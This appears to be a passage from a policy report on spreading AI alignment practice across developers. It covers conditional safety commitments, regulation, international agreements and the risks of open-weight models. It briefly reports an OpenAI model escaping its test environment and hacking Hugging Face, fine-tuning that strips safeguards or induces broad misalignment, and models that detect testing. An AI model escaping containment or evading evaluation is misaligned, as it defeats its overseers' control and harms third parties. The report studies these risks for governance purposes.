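A leader that wanted to pass on its model's alignment would probably have to help other developers copy it. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a method for repairing a model that has lost its safety training. On harmful requests, the model learns to match the probabilities that its original, aligned version gives to each possible next word. On ordinary tasks, it learns to match its own behaviour from just before the repair, to keep its skills. A developer that can only buy the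 leader's text doesn't see all those probabilities, and its model has no aligned original to return to.

### Alignment practice at Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers train their models to behave safely. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies whether safety training survives distillation. It uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 models because all three had rigorous data filtering and safety training. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful and harmless as well as good at reasoning.

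R1 also shows that the computing power required needn't stop a follower from doing this kind of training. According to Lambert, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of chip time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours spent training the underlying model. Most of that reinforcement learning was for reasoning, so the share for alignment was presumably smaller. Lack of knowledge may be a bigger problem for open developers. Lambert says they have repeatedly struggled to reproduce the closed companies' basic techniques, or even to find out what those techniques are.

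Less is public about Chinese companies' plans for catastrophic risks. None of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues list with safety frameworks is from mainland China, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the promise in Seoul. The list includes Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which have all released model weights, so releasing weights does not keep a company off it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute rather than a company, published a framework in July 2025, and the Chinese government has its own AI Safety Governance Framework.

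Chinese companies also take part in international discussions. In 2026, staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group helped draw up a list of safety research priorities with people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list includes how to test models that can detect when they are being tested, so these companies know of the idea. It is much harder to tell whether they use such tests on their own models. Most of the public evidence concerns whether models refuse harmful requests, which is weak evidence of whether they have hidden goals.

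### When sharing a method shortens the lead

A leader that publishes an alignment method may also help its followers build more capable models. RLHF did this by making models much more useful. Lambert expects people to see RLHF as the bridge to later uses of reinforcement learning, such as training models to reason. He also writes that the companies that embraced it early won. One critic of Anthropic argues that its early researchers greatly accelerated AI while giving flawed safety reasons for their work. The critic says this case is deliberately one-sided, and other companies might have developed the same techniques a little later.

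The five-developer example gives a rough idea of the stakes. If the leader keeps its method to itself and does nothing about its followers, total risk is 35%. Suppose publishing the method would save the followers two months of capability work, cutting the leader's lead from six months to four, and that the lost time would raise the leader's own risk from 1% to 3%.

| Followers using the method for safety | Total risk after publication |
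|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One | 30% |
| Two | 23% |
| All four | 7% |

On these invented figures, publishing is worthwhile if at least one follower uses the method for safety. But the leader might instead have used its full lead to protect everyone, which lowered total risk to 8.7%. If four months are too few to protect everyone, publishing raises total risk unless all four followers adopt the method.

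The leader can protect some of its lead by choosing what to share. A description of a fault, a test for it or a model specification does little to improve followers' capabilities. A training method that improves the whole model helps them much more, but they are also most likely to adopt that kind of method. The leader might share such a method only with followers that agree to use it for safety, or wait until followers' models are nearly dangerous. Waiting protects the lead for longer, but may leave followers too little time to make the method work. They needed about five months to make DPO work, even though the paper was public and they were missing only a single number.

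## Commitments that depend on rivals, and rules that bind everyone

A leader that shares a method only with followers who agree to use it makes its own conduct depend on theirs. Several AI companies' safety policies now include similar *conditional commitments*, which are safety promises whose terms change with what other developers do. A promise never to train a dangerous model without strong safeguards is unconditional, but it would be conditional if it lapsed once a competitor trained such a model. The alternative would be a law or treaty that binds every developer, so that no company has to worry about being the only careful one.

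### What three companies promise

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, this meant the company would pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this promise with commitments that depend on competitors, and the July 2026 version keeps them.

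| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
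| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy but follows from the other rows, and people who fear a race worry about that situation most. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. Anthropic describes this addition as mostly a clarification, and it doesn't oblige the company to pause.

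The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the July definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or would roughly double the pace of AI progress. The promise for a clear lead also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, and companies keep their best models secret. In November 2026, three different companies each ranked first on a different measure, so none of them could easily have shown that it had a significant lead.

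Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and one other officer could approve a risk report unless the decision to go ahead relied heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already posed. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, both had to approve it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm what the competitor had done and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change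 and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. It concludes that the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do. The chief executive can reject the safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee that, at the time, he helped to lead. Hardly any voluntary policy could "demand" something of the person who runs the company, which makes the paper's test strict but is also its point about voluntary policies.

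The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures to the whole industry. It says they would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them. All three companies accept that the value of some safety measures depends on what their competitors do, but Google leaves open whether it will act, OpenAI reserves the right to do less, and Anthropic promises to do more when it is well ahead or when everyone else is careful.

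### The case for conditions, and how they can spread

Anthropic's main argument for its change is that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do might also be broken under the pressure of a real race, which would mislead everyone who relied on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, says that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

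But every developer can reason this way. In the five-developer example, total risk was 52%, with one reckless developer at 50% and four careful ones at 1% each. If the four careful developers relax their rules one after another, each letting its own risk rise to 10%, total risk rises to 56%, then 60%, 64% and finally 67%.

No developer adds more than 4.4 percentage points to the risk, and each adds less than the one before. Each can therefore say that its own decision makes little difference in an already dangerous world, but together the four add 15 points. OpenAI's conditions might not prevent this, because all four would still be much more protective than the reckless developer, all could announce what they were doing, and each would decide for itself whether four points was a meaningful increase.

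These clauses make more sense for misuse than for misalignment, because an attacker can switch to a less guarded model, while each company's system adds its own risk of misalignment. A policy could therefore let its safeguards against misuse depend on competitors and keep its rules on misalignment fixed, but none of the three policies divides its rules this way.

Conditional commitments can also raise standards. In a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back if the other does, a promise to match a careful competitor gives that competitor a reason to be careful. This is the purpose of Anthropic's second commitment, but it takes effect only if *all* close competitors can show that they are careful. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of showing this (an invented figure), the chance that all four would is 41%. A company could instead promise to match whatever most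 of its competitors did. That condition would be easier to meet, but it would leave more of the risk from the remaining competitors.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Many other research projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard.

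OpenAI also accepted higher running costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power those runs need. Monitoring is a safeguard rather than an alignment method, but it costs a developer money, as an alignment tax does.

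OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. By the time of the announcement, the company was already rewriting the framework, as it had always expected to do before its models became this dangerous. It could hardly have written exact rules for such a model in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to its rules when it revises them just as they start to constrain it.

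OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and testing of its most powerful models. In November, it confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the argument for conditions. OpenAI slowed down because of what its own system had done, while its competitors kept releasing models through the autumn. It still stayed near the front, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on one benchmark in November. But the first pause lasted only two weeks, which doesn't show that a company could survive a pause of six months. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, because another break-in would have been very costly.

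Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret because it withheld Model 2 but did not broadly slow development. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's situation in the autumn resembles a mild version of this, although its competitors were not necessarily careless.

OpenAI has since asked for shared limits, RBC-Ukraine reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It wants leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. It also wants a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers would revise as safety research, cyber defences and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI argues that this would end the commercial disadvantage careful companies face. It says it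 would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future, and calls on other leading laboratories to take the same view.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards these thresholds with *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts text well, alongside other tests. It considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for a model. But a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily easier or harder to control, so the first threshold would instead require developers to show that they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough. If the standard were voluntary, a developer could still refuse it, and the others would again have to decide whether to carry on alone.

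### Whom the laws reach

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule for everyone, because it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These developers must follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. These extra duties apply to small companies and open-weight developers too, although developers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from some of the paperwork.

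A threshold based on computing power can miss capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU's threshold. They also note that the capability a developer can get from a fixed amount of computing power rises quickly as algorithms and data improve. A threshold that covers only the leaders at first may therefore miss followers who later reach the same capability with less computing power.

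California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, sets an even higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times what R1's training took. Its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach with the same revenue threshold, which Illinois SB 315 also uses.

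A revenue threshold spares small companies duties they may not be able to meet, and few companies with low revenue can afford training at this scale. But a start-up can pay for training with investors' money before it has customers, so it could have a model as dangerous as the leader's and still be exempt from the main duties. A foreign developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them, and a state would struggle to punish a company that has no staff or property there.

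| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Covered if the model poses systemic risk | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they put the model on the EU market | No general exemption, but hard to enforce from a distance |
| Open-weight developers | Full duties only if the model poses systemic risk | No special exemption, but many fall below the thresholds |

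A law that applied to every developer might still not make them all use an alignment method. California requires a company to publish its framework and follow it, but doesn't require the framework to be strong. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons. Such a law might stop a company from quietly abandoning a promise, but it could also encourage the company to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for meeting legal requirements in California and the EU, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also keeps separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy.

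The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk requires more than disclosure. But it applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Lead time matters most for those models, because a leader following the successor plan would do its most dangerous work before releasing anything.

### How a weak standard can make products less safe

For many AI products, one company trains a general model and another adapts it for a use such as medical advice. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how regulating only the second company can lower safety. A regulator might choose this approach because the second company knows how people will use the product.

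In their simplest model, the general developer first brings the technology to a safety level *β*₀, and the specialist then raises it to *β*₁. Revenue is *r* × *β*₁, since customers pay more for a safer product. The general developer gets a share *δ* of the revenue. The two companies' profits are

general developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose *r* is 2, both cost factors are 1, and the companies split revenue equally. Each then earns 1 for every unit of final safety. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units of safety, the point at which adding a little more would cost as much as it earns. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

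Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.9, which is below its current level of 1. The general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety, and its profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The specialist has to do all the safety work, and its profit falls to 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09. That is still better than leaving the market, so it raises safety to 0.9 and no further, and the regulation makes the product less safe than it was before.

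| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 and 0.09 |
| General developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 and 0.84 |

The last row shows why companies might want to be regulated. Each company pays for its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. A standard that binds both assures each company that the other will do its part, and both make more money.

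The result depends on which company the standard binds and how strict it is. In this example, a standard of 0.7 for the specialist alone would change nothing, because the general developer would lose by relying on that standard. A standard of 1.2 would raise safety but leave the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues also model companies that bargain over revenue and choose performance as well as safety. In that model, weak rules on specialists alone still backfire in a wide range of cases.

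The model concerns safety that customers will pay for, so it is of little use for understanding hidden misalignment. It also describes partners in a supply chain rather than competitors. Still, it gives a reason not to regulate only the companies that adapt an AI model and leave out the one that trains it. The EU regulates both. California's frontier law concentrates on the companies that train the largest AI models, which avoids the backfiring in this example but may leave risky adaptations to other laws.

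### A plan to bind everyone

*AI 2040* describes the fullest plan for bringing all the leading developers under common rules. Its Plan A begins with the US and China and would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out its four principles:

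- Governments prohibit the rapid improvement that would follow if AI took over AI research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040.
- Developers publish what they do in their research data centres, including their training and alignment methods. Customers' conversations stay private, and so do model weights.
- Several companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leader.
- If the agreement collapses, governments destroy the computing power built since it began.

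Openness gives followers the leader's alignment methods immediately and lets outsiders see whether a company uses them properly. Since everybody moves slowly, a developer also has time to make a method work and loses less by accepting an alignment tax. But publishing a method doesn't force anyone to use it. Under Plan A there would be no global regulator, so each country would have to impose safety rules on its own companies while the other countries checked that it did.

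The fourth principle deals with a danger that the slowdown creates. The world would keep building chips, so if the agreement broke down, companies could race with far more computing power than before. Epoch AI recently estimated that the total grows 2.6-fold a year, a rate that would make it about 119 times as large after five years. To make the new chips easy to destroy, each side could give its rival a switch that disables them, or the two countries could build data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

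By the plan's own estimates, checking compliance looks technically feasible. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The plan assumes that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but less so during the plan's pause in the mid-2030s, when they would stop advancing and a secret project could read everything they had published.

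The political obstacles are larger. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Axios points to a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo replies that good policies are still worth recommending, even to people who probably won't listen.

He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only around six months. Both could be right if Chinese companies caught up by copying and then slowed down because they had nothing new to copy.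 But once they had caught up, they would have a strong incentive to do more research of their own.

Readers of Plan A have also objected to its openness. Someone might use a newly published technique to make an old open-weight model dangerous. Although chips can be destroyed under the plan, nobody could withdraw the technique. But secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking what companies were doing and leave developers behind the leader without the best alignment methods.

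Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous research instead of publishing it. They propose an agreement in which the US and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitors those above 10²², and prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer. The agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They insist on worldwide enforcement because they expect that if only the US and China stopped, the next-closest country would catch up within a couple of years.

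The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would cover small developers that Plan A's monitoring of large data centres might miss, but countries would have to police research as well as chips. They acknowledge that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Their plan has the stronger case if alignment will take decades or if better algorithms will soon make dangerous AI cheap to train. The case for Plan A depends on carefully supervised AI being able to do much of the alignment research, because Kokotajlo doubts that people could finish it in a decade without AI's help.

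## Safeguards after model weights are published

Laws and agreements can bind only identifiable developers. Identifying them becomes much harder once a developer publishes its model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train it further. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can repair or withdraw it, as OpenAI did after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

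The developer can't see what people do with the model or deny anyone access. It can forbid some uses in the licence, but it may struggle to enforce this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

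### Who counts as a developer

Someone who retrains an open-weight model decides how the new version behaves, so they count as another developer under the adoption requirement, even though they paid for almost none of the original training. This means that "every developer able to build a dangerous system" includes people nobody can list.

Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sorts people who use published weights into four groups: ordinary users who don't modify them, skilled developers with modest hardware, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Few people can retrain the largest models well because the hardware is expensive, but a single capable team can publish its version for everyone else to download.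 Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

In the five-developer example, total risk was 4.9% when all five used the alignment method. Suppose one of them publishes its weights, and *n* people make versions without the method's protection. If each version has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe and all failures are independent, total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

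| Modified versions | Total risk if *q* is 0.01% | Total risk if *q* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 65% |

These figures are invented and probably too pessimistic, because versions of one model share many weaknesses and so would often fail together, and most versions of today's models couldn't cause a catastrophe. Still, even a very small risk from each version can add up to outweigh everything the five companies achieved. Nobody could persuade a thousand strangers to adopt a method, so a method that everyone must use works only if it survives retraining or if nobody publishes a model capable enough to be dangerous.

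Holding back dangerous weights works only if every developer does it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The least cautious publisher therefore determines what everyone can download, which makes restraint a weakest-link good.

### What publication does to misuse and misalignment

Suppose a follower adopts the leader's method in full and trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. While the weights are private, this makes the model harder to misuse. Once they are public, an attacker can remove the refusals and keep the model's abilities, so the follower may still have given a malicious user a dangerous model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools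 for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety.

A modified copy could become a dangerous misaligned agent. Somebody might create one on purpose by training a copy to seek power. That would begin as misuse, but the person might soon lose control of the copy.

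Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Training on harmless, commonly used data can have this effect, according to Tse and colleagues, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. The Second Key Update describes models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Someone who wants to change one behaviour may therefore change many others without noticing.

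None of these experiments shows a modified copy pursuing long-term goals of its own. Tse and colleagues don't list loss of control among the risks that publication makes worse, because they find "no substantial evidence" that publication increases it. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes its models. The lack of evidence is also only weakly reassuring because developers can't observe what happens to a model after release, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A misaligned copy would need chips to run on and might face stronger closed systems, which is a better reason for optimism.

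A hidden flaw in the original model may be more serious than anything its users add, because every product built on the model can inherit it and the developer can't make anyone install a fix.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

If people can strip out a model's refusals, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. In the most thorough public test of this approach, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The models all had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, but some were trained on data without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

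The filter searched each document for keywords from a list. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two keywords, which removed 8–9% of the data. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small AI model, which checked whether they were actually about the dangerous subjects. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and on one type of question they did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss in other subjects. The team next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best defences added after training.

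This result is strong, but the models were all small, handled only text and were less capable than other open models of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A more capable model might learn the same facts from fewer documents, so it might need a stricter filter. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example in a scientific paper. In cyber security, filtering might not work without making the model less useful to defenders, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

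Filtering seems to do little to prevent misalignment. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or following a set of principles. If so, it can keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen without improving its goals.

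Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025 to see which developers mention removing unsafe data. Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft mentioned it, though some wrote only a few sentences and some were describing later stages of training. DeepSeek and Z.ai did not mention it, but they may still do it. Casper and colleagues also report that the version of filtering OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, which shows that success depends on how the filtering is done.

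### Making models resist retraining

A developer can also alter a finished model to make dangerous abilities harder to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Before any retraining, it suppressed the unwanted biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. But even retraining on harmless text quickly undid the suppression, while it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

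Circuit breaking did have one advantage: it stopped models from using dangerous information in a document they had just read, which filtering could not do. Models with both defences did best overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

Other defences have similar weaknesses. Casper and colleagues find that outside testers usually undo them with much less retraining than their inventors reported, and that the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge. They think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make that retraining burdensome. This might stop a careless user or a lone amateur, but would protect less against a well-funded group.

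Tse and colleagues describe a newer idea. During training, a developer confines certain abilities to a separate part of the model, then publishes the model without that part. The developer would not have to hide those abilities inside the published weights, but researchers have shown the method only on a small scale. None of the ten families' reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

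### Testing the worst case before release

Developers who test a model only in its intended use learn little about what others could turn it into once its weights are published. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the most dangerous versions itself. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, then compared the results with other models, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

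The modified versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), Zhang notes that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A good score on such a test doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, but the margin of safety could be thin.

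Worst-case testing shows only how dangerous the testers managed to make a model, and another group might make it more dangerous with more data or a later technique. Only the developer of a closed model could then add restrictions. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by how dangerous a well-resourced group could make it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

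Gpt-oss was the only one of the ten model families whose developer reported such a test. If other developers skip the test, or publish their weights despite a bad result, OpenAI's caution protects people only from the risks of its own model.

### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a developer first gives a few testers access to a model on its own servers, then admits more users, and publishes the weights last. This lets the developer study how people use the model while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

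Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the model's potential for harmful use and first had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is a single case rather than an experiment, and the account, which Z.ai helped to write, omits what the partners found and what result would have stopped the release. The staged release was still a change from the previous year, when none of the ten families' reports, including the one for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned the practice.

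The delay gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the model freely. To keep some control permanently, a developer could hold back part of the model on its own servers, or make it run only on approved hardware. But Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large model, and that locking a model to special hardware could be too expensive for smaller developers. A model restricted in these ways also wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense, because users couldn't run the whole model independently.

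### How much risk open weights add

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, because researchers need to examine or change what happens inside the model. Open weights also let outsiders check a company's claims without its permission. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, gave independent researchers a near-frontier model to study. The Claude agents that found ways to reduce deception and sycophancy also worked on a small open-weight model.

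Publishing weights can also prevent one company or country from controlling advanced AI, a danger of leader-only adoption. People can adapt an open-weight model to a language that large companies neglect, or run it where sensitive data must stay on site. Security teams can use one on their own machines without depending on a supplier. It is unclear whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in cyber security, at least in the short term, and notes that defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in critical systems.

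Advocates of open release often argue from *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. If criminals can already get equally good help elsewhere, publishing another model changes little. OpenAI used a version of this argument when it compared gpt-oss with already available models.

The argument is stronger when the existing model is also open. A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests and ban users, so an open model with the same abilities may add considerable risk. The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 5% to the risk from those already available. Ten releases that each add the full 5% would all pass this test, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

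But a developer that counts only the added risk of misuse will overlook the harm of keeping models closed. Casper and colleagues think some models might enable serious misuse if published, even with safeguards, while others might hinder science or concentrate power if kept private. They also think some models could be dangerous either way. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

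## How far open-weight models trail, and what the interval allows

Nobody can withdraw a capability once an open-weight model has it, so it matters how long closed models have it first. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. During that time, a few identifiable companies decide who can use the capability and can watch for misuse, and everyone else can prepare for open-weight models to have it.

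### Measuring the lag

Open-weight lag, like most estimates of lead time, is usually a backward-looking measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as the time between an open model's release and the date when a closed model first reached the same score. On the Artificial Analysis index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

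Scores are also uncertain, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Epoch AI allows for this in its estimate that open-weight models trailed by four months in early 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated every score many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up with the closed frontier of that date.

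This rule resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor, so noisier data produce a shorter lag. If Epoch AI had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

### Three months, or twelve

The estimates differ because researchers tested different models on different skills. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could carry out cyber attacks. The 70 short tasks ranged from ones suited to technical people with little security knowledge to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

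AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so it trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test. AISI's overall range of four to seven months therefore describes only the best open-weight model. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

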